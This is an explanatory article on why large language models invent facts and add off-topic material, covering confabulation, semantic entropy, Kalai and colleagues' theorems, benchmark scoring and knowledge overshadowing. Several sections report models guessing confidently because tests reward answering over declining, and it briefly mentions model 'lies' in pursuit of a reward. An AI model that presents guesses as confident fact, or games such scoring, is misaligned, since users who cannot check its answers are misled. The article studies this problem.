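# Invented facts and off-topic material in answers from large language models

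## Two faults in an answer: invented facts and unrelated material

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text in reply to text. People increasingly use these chatbots to look things up, as they used search engines and reference books. The answers sometimes contain facts that the model made up, such as a court ruling that no court gave or a reference to an article that nobody wrote. They also sometimes contain material on a subject the user didn't ask about, which may be true. Both faults can appear in the same sentence, but they have different causes and need different tests, and a remedy for one may have no effect on the other.

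### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, write the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x as the product of these steps:

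P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and everything the model has already written. The formula doesn't measure whether the answer is true. If "Toronto" is more likely than "Ottawa" after "The capital of Canada is", the model will tend to write Toronto. Anh-Hoang and colleagues describe hallucination as the case where the false answer has a higher probability than the true one. This is slightly too strict, because chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, in line with their probabilities, so a false answer with a 30% chance will still come up about three times in ten.

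The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. This produces a program that continues documents. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers by people or other models, adjusting the weights to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely.

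A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. The weights do not list facts with their sources, so the model can produce a correct date without any record of where the date came from. The model can also draw on its context, which is all the text it receives when it answers: the developer's instructions, any stored memories about the user, the earlier turns of the conversation, documents and the question itself.

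In closed-book answering, the model receives no documents and relies only on its parametric knowledge. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program first searches a collection or the web and adds the passages it finds to the context. The model still writes its answer token by token. A passage containing the right date makes that date much more probable in the answer, but doesn't guarantee that the model will copy it. Developers can also change the weights instead of the context by training a model further on text from one field, such as medicine or law.

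### Invented facts

A confabulation is a specific, plausible statement that a model makes up and presents as fact. For example, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, a model from Meta, what the protein STARD10 does. The protein transfers lipids, but the model answered that it inhibits the mTOR pathway and named the two protein complexes through which it supposedly does so. On further runs, its answers, which also read like textbook statements, gave STARD10 a role in the cell's internal skeleton, then in the shuffling of genes during meiosis, then in the breakdown of fats in the liver.

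The word "confabulation" comes from neurology, where it means a false memory that fills a gap in memory. Doctors see it mostly in people with severe memory loss from dementia or from Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. As de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, these patients typically believe what they say, and the story often fits well enough with the rest of their lives.

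"Hallucination" is a more common term than "confabulation" for facts that a model invents, but some psychiatrists dislike it. In their field, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, such as a voice when nobody is speaking, and a language model perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued early on for choosing the metaphor more carefully, in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. De Boer and colleagues prefer "confabulation" for language models and find "hallucination" a better fit for speech-recognition software, which sometimes transcribes words when there is only silence or background noise. They draw only a limited comparison with patients. Both patients and models fill gaps with something coherent, but a model has no memories of its own life to lose, and it fills the gaps by predicting tokens.

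Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the random choice of tokens. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly names the mutant protein KRAS G12C and sometimes names KRAS G12D. The definition excludes common misconceptions that the model learned and repeats every time, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, because they consider it unhelpful to group such different mechanisms together. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on measuring how unsure a model is, uses much the same definition.

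The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "confabulation" as a risk in its 2024 risk profile for generative AI. It uses the term for false content that a system presents with confidence, which is roughly what others call hallucination.

The narrow sense suits people who build detectors, since they can run a question ten times and see whether the answers agree. It is less useful to a reader, who sees only one answer and can't tell whether the model would give it again. An invention that the model repeats every time also does just as much damage. The working definition, a made-up statement presented as fact, covers both inventions that change from run to run and those that repeat.

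Lies, outdated facts and copied errors can look the same as invented facts. A lie requires an intention to deceive, and *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, treats the lack of that intention as one difference between AI errors and much human misinformation. An outdated fact was once correct, such as last year's visa fee. A copied error comes from a source, such as a web page in the training data that lists the wrong fee. De Boer and colleagues call a model that repeats such an error misinformed.

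These distinctions are much easier to define than to apply in an experiment. To tell an invented fact from a copied error, a researcher would have to find the page the model copied, and simply counting wrong answers doesn't require that search. Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect arbitrary errors, but the answer keys they score against only separate right from wrong, so learned misconceptions are counted together with arbitrary errors.

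### Factuality and faithfulness

A factuality error is a statement that conflicts with real-world facts, while a faithfulness error is one that the supplied text contradicts or does not support. The two often occur together. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the FDA rejected the vaccine is both false and unfaithful to the article.

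But if the article itself had wrongly reported a rejection, a summary that repeated the error would still be faithful, and one that corrected it from parametric knowledge would be unfaithful. A high faithfulness score for a RAG system is therefore good evidence that its answers are true only if the documents it retrieves are accurate.

Factuality and faithfulness are safer terms than intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, which many papers use but define inconsistently. Cossio calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the input and extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data or with reality. Anh-Hoang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for information that is absent from the source and that nobody can immediately call wrong. In *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, Daitx and Amar (2025) call contradictions of the reference documents "extrinsic"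 in the introduction and "intrinsic" in the method section.

### Unrelated material

Off-topic material is content, true or false, that the question did not call for and that comes from another subject. Definitions of hallucination often include it. Anh-Hoang and colleagues' definition covers content unrelated to the prompt, and Cossio quotes one that includes "irrelevant" output. Such definitions group off-topic material with invented facts, though a reader would want to keep the two separate. Anh-Hoang and colleagues imagine a model that explains the extinction of the dinosaurs by volcanic eruptions on Venus, which is both false and off-topic. A correct paragraph about the volcanoes of Venus in the same answer would also be off-topic, but a fact-checker would pass it because it contains no false statement.

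Padding, such as a compliment on the question, a restatement of it or a closing offer of more help, wastes the reader's time but differs from unrelated material because it doesn't introduce another subject. Useful background goes beyond the literal question but is relevant to what the user is trying to do. There is no sharp line between useful background and unrelated material. Daitx and Amar, who study advice to people who want to study abroad, expect an answer about the documents for a study permit to mention proof of funds, although that is a question of money. They consider housing less relevant. Most people would probably agree, but housing would be relevant to a student whose permit depended on having an address.

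### One question, four answers

To illustrate the definitions, suppose someone asks, "How long do ball python eggs take to hatch?" The ball python is an African snake that people keep as a pet, and its eggs hatch after about two months in an incubator. Python is also a programming language.

| | On topic | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "About two months, if you keep them warm." | "Python numbers the items in a list from zero." |
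| **False** | "Exactly 94 days, according to the 2011 Hartwell incubation survey." | "Guido van Rossum released Python in 1979." |

The 94-day figure is a classic confabulation, a precise number attributed to a survey that doesn't exist. A test of relevance wouldn't catch it, because it addresses the question. The remark about lists is true but off topic, so it would pass a test of truth. The sentence about 1979 fails both tests. The language came out in 1991, but correcting the date wouldn't be enough, because the snake's owner has no use for the language's release date.

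Answers to the same question can also include borderline cases. "Pythons are fascinating animals!" is padding, but "Cooler eggs take longer" is useful background. If the model had found the figure of 94 days on a careless breeder's website, the answer would be just as wrong, but the error would be copied rather than invented.

Real answers rarely fit into one cell of the table. A model may well give the correct two months, cite the imaginary survey as its source and finish with a line about lists. A single mark for the whole answer would hide which parts were correct, invented or unrelated.

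### Checking an answer claim by claim

The usual solution is to split the answer into single claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself, and to check them one at a time. An answer with ten claims, eight of which pass, scores 0.8. The score measures factuality if the checker compares the claims with the world, using an encyclopedia or an expert, and faithfulness if the checker compares them only with the documents that the model received.

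Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little else about them online. Software extracted 150 factual claims from the biographies, and the researchers labelled each one true or false by hand.

They then tried to predict the false ones without looking anything up. For each claim, a language model wrote questions to which the claim could have been the answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. With the original claim that makes four answers. The software put answers in the same group if each one implied the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one meaning, and it computed the entropy over the groups:

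H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the answers that fall in group c. If all four answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, H is log 2, about 0.69, and if all four differ, H is log 4, about 1.39. A high value is a warning sign that the model is making things up. Farquhar and colleagues call this measure semantic entropy, and on the biographies it did better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

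They tested it more widely on short answers, with ten runs per question and 30 combinations of model and task. When a wrong answer and a right one were paired at random, the wrong one had the higher entropy about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed over the exact wording and 50% for guessing. The measure is useful, but a user who relied on it alone would still miss many wrong answers. Some failures are mundane, as when the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. The narrow definition creates a deeper limit, because a model that gave 94 days on every run would score zero and look trustworthy.

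### Scoring relevance: advice to international students

Claim-checking cannot catch the line about Python lists, because the line is true. Relevance needs its own score, and the work of Daitx and Amar shows what such a score can and can't do. Both work for ApplyBoard, a company that helps students apply to universities abroad, and they tested a range of 2025 models on questions from its own advising work. Student advising is a good test of relevance because a simple question such as "Can I study in Country X?" may touch on visas, money, housing and admissions, and the model has to work out which of these the student needs to hear about.

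They measured relevance with a Ragas metric that needs no reference documents. Ragas, an open-source toolkit, has a language model write questions that the answer would fit, then measures how close those are to the real question. Digressions and boilerplate lower the score. Two other checks measured how well the answer was supported. The first calculates the share of claims that the question and the reference documents support. The second, ANAH v2, splits the answer into small units, sets aside the filler, and counts the units that the references contradict or fail to support.

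The models ranked differently on relevance and faithfulness. The open-source model in the comparison ranked high on relevance but had the worst faithfulness, because its answers stayed on the subject but added requirements that were not in the references. Anthropic's Claude models led on relevance but made more unsupported claims under ANAH v2, while Google's Gemini models were the most faithful. Models that reason step by step before they answer tended to cover related topics too. When asked about a visa, for example, they would also discuss finances and timelines, which helped when the question spanned several areas and otherwise lowered their scores.

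The ranking of companies shouldn't carry much weight, because Daitx and Amar call the overall levels broadly similar, the question set is private, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The more durable finding is that an answer can score well on relevance and badly on support, as the snake example would suggest.

The study does not yield a rate of off-topic material, though, because its relevance score drops for boilerplate as well as for a stray paragraph about housing. Daitx and Amar also had a judge mark each answer as correct, partial or wrong, but an answer could be "partial" either because it left something out or because it included an area that nobody needed. They also recorded whether the first area a model chose was one of the expected ones. This is closer to a measure of off-topic material, but it would miss an answer that starts in the right area and moves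 to an unrelated one later.

### Why users miss these faults

All these methods need reference documents, repeated runs or a second model as judge. An ordinary user has only one answer and an impression of it that depends largely on style. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. Good style fully compensated for the errors in users' ratings.

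An experiment by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State suggests part of the reason users trust wrong answers. People tend to be wary of machines because they assume machines lack human intuition and judgement. Liao and Sundar found that a more conversational chatbot weakens this assumption, and users then trust it more, even when its information is "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Sundar guesses that users feel a reply to their exact question is tailor-made.

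An obvious remedy is to give people a way to check answers. Liao and Sundar found that verification tools can make users more sceptical. In *The Decision to Verify*, however, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people kept relying on the chatbot even though they had fact-checking tools. Whether people checked depended on the user, as some always did and others never did. A warm manner in the chatbot made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. Those who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though careful people might have done better anyway. Both findings about verification tools can be true if the tools help the people who use them.

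All of these experiments deal with false information. Off-topic material is surely easier to spot when it is plainly unrelated to the question, such as a line about lists in an answer about snake eggs. It is harder to spot when it comes from a related subject and the reader is new to both subjects. A student applying for a first study permit, for example, may not know whether a paragraph about housing belongs in the answer.

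## Why language models invent facts

A chatbot that lacks a fact will often write something plausible instead of "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek wrote "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB is the PanGenome Graph Builder, a genomics program. All three chatbots were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked where the user had seen the letters.

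Kalai and colleagues argue mathematically in *Nature* that a model that has only learned to predict text will guess at facts it has no way of working out, even if everything in its training text is true. They say developers could train much of this guessing away, but the tests developers use to compare models reward it. Three of the four authors wrote the original preprint at OpenAI, which competes on those tests.

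### From writing answers to judging them

Kalai and colleagues mathematically compare the task of writing a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They show how to turn any language model into a judge. If every judge must make many mistakes about a set of facts, the model must write many errors about them.

The proof starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For one person's birthday, written in a fixed format, V contains the right date and E contains the 364 wrong ones. V can also contain replies such as "I don't know". The model assigns each text x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to the texts in E.

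The judge then takes an exam. Half of the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. For each item, the judge compares p̂(x) with 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. It passes the text as valid if p̂(x) is higher and rejects it otherwise. Its share of mistakes is err_iiv, where "iiv" is short for "is it valid". Theorem 1 holds for any language model, provided that the training data contain no errors:

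err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right, as with birthdays. The last term, δ, measures calibration, the match between a forecaster's probabilities and what actually happens. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the texts the judge passes as valid and the share of the training data those texts make up. Pretraining keeps this difference small because training is a search for changes that improve the model's predictions. If the model gave those texts too much probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down would be such a change.

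The factor of 2 comes from the mistakes a judge can make. The judge may accept an error as valid, which requires the model to give that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error has only a 1/(2|E|) chance of being an exam item, so the model writes it at least twice as often as the judge misclassifies it on the exam. The judge may also reject valid texts. Suppose the rejected texts make up 30% of the training data, and so 15% of the exam. A calibrated model must also put about 30% of its output below the threshold. Valid texts can account for little of this output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E| there. Nearly all of the 30% therefore consists of errors, which is twice the judge's 15%.

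If a person's birthday is missing from the training data and the model can't answer "I don't know", the best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is right about the wrong dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the exam, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%. If the model had learned the date and gave it a probability close to 1, the judge would make no mistakes, and the bound would fall to about zero and no longer constrain the error rate.

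Judging whether text is correct is easy when there is a pattern to learn. Models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes because both follow patterns, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. Judging can also fail because the model is the wrong kind for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. If a sentence about a woman and a sentence about a man both break off at "out of", the right endings might be "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word in both, so it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Today's models have a milder version of this problem when counting the letters in a word, because they process text as tokens rather than letters.

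### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can list the birthdays missing from a training set, but a method devised by Alan Turing can estimate how much such gaps matter. The proportion of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. For example, if a fifth of the butterflies in a collection are the only ones of their species there, the next one caught has about a one-in-five chance of belonging to a new species.

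Kalai and colleagues apply this estimate to what they call arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random, so no other fact helps to work it out. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, every training method then produces a model for which

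err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The second term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, the third is about 1.5 points, and δ is close to zero for a pretrained model. The model should therefore be wrong on at least 18% of birthday questions, and on larger datasets this figure approaches the 20% that Kalai and colleagues give for this example. With only a million statements, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the lower bound falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate not much above the singleton rate, so in this idealised setting the lowest error rate such a model can achieve is close to 20%.

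The errors come from questions about people whose birthdays never appear in the training data. Birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how often such questions will come up. A model may well get those birthdays right, since a large model can memorise a date from a single obituary. The estimate assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even higher error rates where it fails.

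Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either. A model that imitates its text can learn how often writers admit ignorance, but it can't learn from what a writer didn't know where the gaps in its own training are. The theorem already allows for any number of such admissions. An earlier version, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), included neither admissions nor prompts. Kalai and colleagues say that experiments on real models by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

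The theorem gives little reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Almost all country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong, which is consistent with the theorem. But chatbots became notorious for false references to books and articles, even though few references should be singletons. A published article appears in the journal, on its author's web page, in CVs and in other people's bibliographies. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there was no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false references.

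Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may make up references because of their design, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact and can't be used to predict how often a model will make up a reference. Other mechanisms also cause errors on well-documented subjects. In knowledge overshadowing, for example, a frequent association displaces a rarer one.

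### Why guessing survives later training

Chatbots are trained further after pretraining, and Theorem 1 sets no useful minimum on the error rate of a model that has stopped imitating its training text. For example, further training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" to every question about birthdays, although the training text always gave a date. The model would never make an error, but its output would differ from the text as much as possible, so δ would be 1 and the right-hand side of the inequality would be negative. Kalai and colleagues accept this and expect a well-trained assistant to be poorly calibrated in their sense.

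Later training does reduce invention in practice, although some forms, such as fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model, can increase it. Kalai and colleagues argue that so much guessing remains because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer, meaning that it would be right on 60 out of 100 such questions. It scores 0.6 points on average if it answers and nothing if it declines. Even a model that is 2% sure scores 0.02 points on average by answering, so declining never gives a higher average score on such a test.

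Now suppose each error loses 3 points. Answering scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so declining, which still scores 0, is better. In general, with a penalty of L points per error, answering is better only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for an error | Chance of being right above which it pays to answer | Average score for answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
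| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Penalties of this kind are an old idea in school exams. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, compares language models to students who bluff on hard questions. Of the ten benchmarks it examines from popular leaderboards, only WildBench, which uses real user chats, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. An answer that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 on WildBench's ten-point scale, so "I don't know" would probably score lower than a fair answer with factual errors, which gets 5 or 6.

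A model's accuracy doesn't show how often it answers wrongly rather than declining to answer. Two OpenAI models differ sharply in this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which a certain Mexican politician was vice president. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined 63.2% of the questions. o4-mini is more accurate, but if a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining earns zero, it scores about −56 per 100 questions, against about −5 for GPT-5-mini.

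Kalai and colleagues then tested what happens to a developer who tries to reduce invention. They used the same 4,326 questions and four leading models of late 2025, with a simple consistency check. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise it declines. The method is similar to semantic entropy but requires less computation, since it uses two runs instead of ten.

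| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

(The figures for wrong answers come from subtracting the published score at a penalty of 1 from the accuracy, so they may be off by a point.)

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the four models. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who adopted it would rank lower on an ordinary leaderboard.

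Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the question, an approach they call an open rubric. They repeated the experiment with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, telling the model each time what declining was worth. The check now improved every model's score at every penalty. It helped a little even at a penalty of 0, because the model then used it to pick the better of its two answers instead of declining. GPT-5-mini also overtook o4-mini on accuracy, by 21.8% to 20.2%, once the researchers instructed both models to make their best guess.

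At penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models scored below zero without the check. A program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. The models did decline more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that more than a quarter of the definite answers were wrong, although the instructions made it worthwhile to answer only when more than 75% sure. So the scoring of public tests can't fully explain why models invent facts, since these models guessed too much even when they were told the scoring rules.

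The experiment shows which methods a scoring system would favour, but not that scoring systems caused models to guess in the first place. Testing that would require training two copies of a model under different rules and comparing them. Human ratings may also encourage guessing, since users in the Radboud study forgave an eloquent chatbot's errors. Kalai and colleagues concede that open rubrics differ from normal use, since users rarely say how sure they want the chatbot to be. A scheme that marks answers only as right, wrong or declined also has no category for a reply such as "I would guess 1833".

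### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

To decline the right questions, a model needs some internal way to tell what it can answer from what it can't. Researchers have found mechanisms that do roughly this, and a way they can fail.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time. They broke its activity down into features, which are patterns that each respond to a recognisable concept, and mapped how these features strengthen or weaken one another. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, but a familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it can't find such a person when asked the same about Michael Batkin,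 a made-up name.

The researchers then artificially switched on the "known" features while asking about Michael Batkin, and the model answered that he plays chess. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

The same mechanism can cause errors without any intervention. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and told it to say "I don't know" if it wasn't sure. It named a famous image-recognition paper by other people. They think the model recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the default refusal, but could not recall a paper he had written. This could account for some of the errors that the singleton theorem leaves unexplained, because a model can recognise a famous name without having learned every detail about the person.

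In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had reported something similar in open models, mainly Google's Gemma 2. They collected names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and sorted them by whether the model could state facts about them correctly. They then found directions in the model's internal activity that separated known names from unknown ones across all four categories. Pushing the activity in the "known" direction made the chat version invent details about unknown players, while pushing it in the "unknown" direction made it refuse questions about famous ones.

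These directions were already present in the base version of the model, before any chat training, and they also controlled refusals in the chat version. It seems that pretraining gives a model some ability to recognize names it has seen, and that later training connects this to declining to answer. If so, developers can build self-knowledge from this existing signal, but they need to use it better and make it more specific than whether the model has seen a name before.

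Both studies looked at fairly small models and simple questions about named things. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some evidence suggests that newer models also fail to act on their uncertainty. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

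### Whether invention is inevitable

Some researchers have argued that no amount of training can stop language models from hallucinating. The best-known proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024). They treat a model as a computable function from one text to another, and truth as a function that gives every input a single correct output. They define hallucination as the model's output differing from the correct one.

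The proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. It numbers the models h₀, h₁, h₂, … and the possible inputs s₀, s₁, s₂, …. It then defines f so that f(s₀) differs from the output of h₀, f(s₁) differs from the outputs of h₀ and h₁, f(s₂) differs from those of the first three models, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The proof is sound, but it is hard to draw practical conclusions from it. It shows that for any list of models, there is some set of truths on which every model makes mistakes, and Xu and colleagues construct that set to produce this result. The proof can't be used to predict how many mistakes a model will make about birthdays or drug doses. More importantly, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination under their definition whenever it differs from f.

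Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as a valid reply and reach the opposite conclusion, that hallucination is an unintended result of training objectives and incentives rather than an inherent defect of language models. The two results are compatible because the definitions of hallucination differ. A program that declines every question always hallucinates under Xu and colleagues' definition but never under Kalai and colleagues'. A model that must answer every question will sometimes be wrong, since it cannot know some answers, such as an unlisted birthday, but it can avoid making things up if it is allowed to decline.

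Kalai and colleagues' definition is more useful to someone looking things up, because an honest refusal is annoying but not misleading. However, they have shown only that a model can avoid inventing facts, which it could easily do by declining every question. Researchers would need to measure how much useful knowledge a model must withhold to stop guessing.

### What closed-book tests measure

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of what models know and whether they hold back when unsure. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Models get no documents or search, and are told to answer only if they are confident. Only an expert in the field should know the answers, so the rates of invented facts are much higher than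 a user would see on everyday questions.

Another model marks the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the requested decimal place, and "28.0" is incorrect. "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The headline figure, or net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. The "hallucination rate" is a different fraction:

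hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This figure measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it has failed to give the right one. It excludes correct answers, so it is not the share of all the model's answers that are wrong. It also counts every wrong answer, including misconceptions the model copied from its training text.

The difference matters a great deal for the strongest models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model answered about 12% of the expert-level questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate sounds alarming by comparison, at about 57%, because it is that 12% divided by the 21% of questions the model failed to get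 right.

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rates on the same list, at 4% each. Whatever their accuracy, they answered at most about 4% of all the questions wrongly, because the wrong answers are 4% of a smaller group. For a user who can't check the answer, this restraint may be more useful than Fable's extra knowledge. These rates also settle part of the argument about inevitability, since they show that a leading model can decline nearly all the expert questions it can't answer.

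But a model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, came third with 8%. On an earlier version of the list, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model that gets 5 questions out of 100 right, gets 1 wrong and declines 94 has a hallucination rate of about 1%, but it is almost useless as a reference work.

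Models have improved quickly since the launch. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models, and only three had a net score above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, with 39% of the questions correct, but its hallucination rate was 81%. The current version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so the rise from 4.8 to 67 understates the improvement.

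Most of the recent gains among the top models have come from knowledge, though sometimes the models have also guessed more. When Claude Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5, accuracy on the original questions rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The net score works out to about 43 for both models because the additional right and wrong answers cancelled out. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 similarly declined fewer closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower.

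Whether a model ranks higher by answering when unsure depends on how the benchmark is scored, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 took first place on Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index while its hallucination rate rose to 50% because it answered more often when unsure. According to Artificial Analysis, the index now gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a separate 5% to avoiding hallucination. This is close to the penalty for errors that Kalai and colleagues wanted in main leaderboards, though the models aren't shown these weights.

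The formula can lower a very knowledgeable model's score when it gives one more correct answer. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. If it then answers one of those 9 correctly, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). The first change adds 0.10 points to the index and the second subtracts 0.14, so the index falls. A fixed penalty for each error would avoid this.

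Still, models have begun to benefit from guessing less. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains on the index to fewer hallucinations and better performance as an agent. A month later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index and also led on AA-Omniscience, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Fable 5.2 has since overtaken it on the net score, though it guesses far more.

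## Unrelated content that comes from training

An answer can go off topic even when the prompt contains only the question. Besides facts, a model learns which words and subjects tend to appear together, and a strong association can override what the user asked. Researchers use the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where the model ignores part of the question and in effect answers a more common one. They use "semantic leakage" for cases where a word in the prompt affects a part of the answer to which it is irrelevant. Later training can also make a model bring up one subject whatever the user asks.

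### Knowledge overshadowing

When researchers asked a language model for a famous singer in North Korea, it named Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains the answer as a competition between "North Korea" and "singer" in the question. Text about North Korea mentions Kim so often that the country's name alone makes his name probable, and the word "singer" does too little to change that. The answer is false, and it is also partly off topic because it moves from music to politics.

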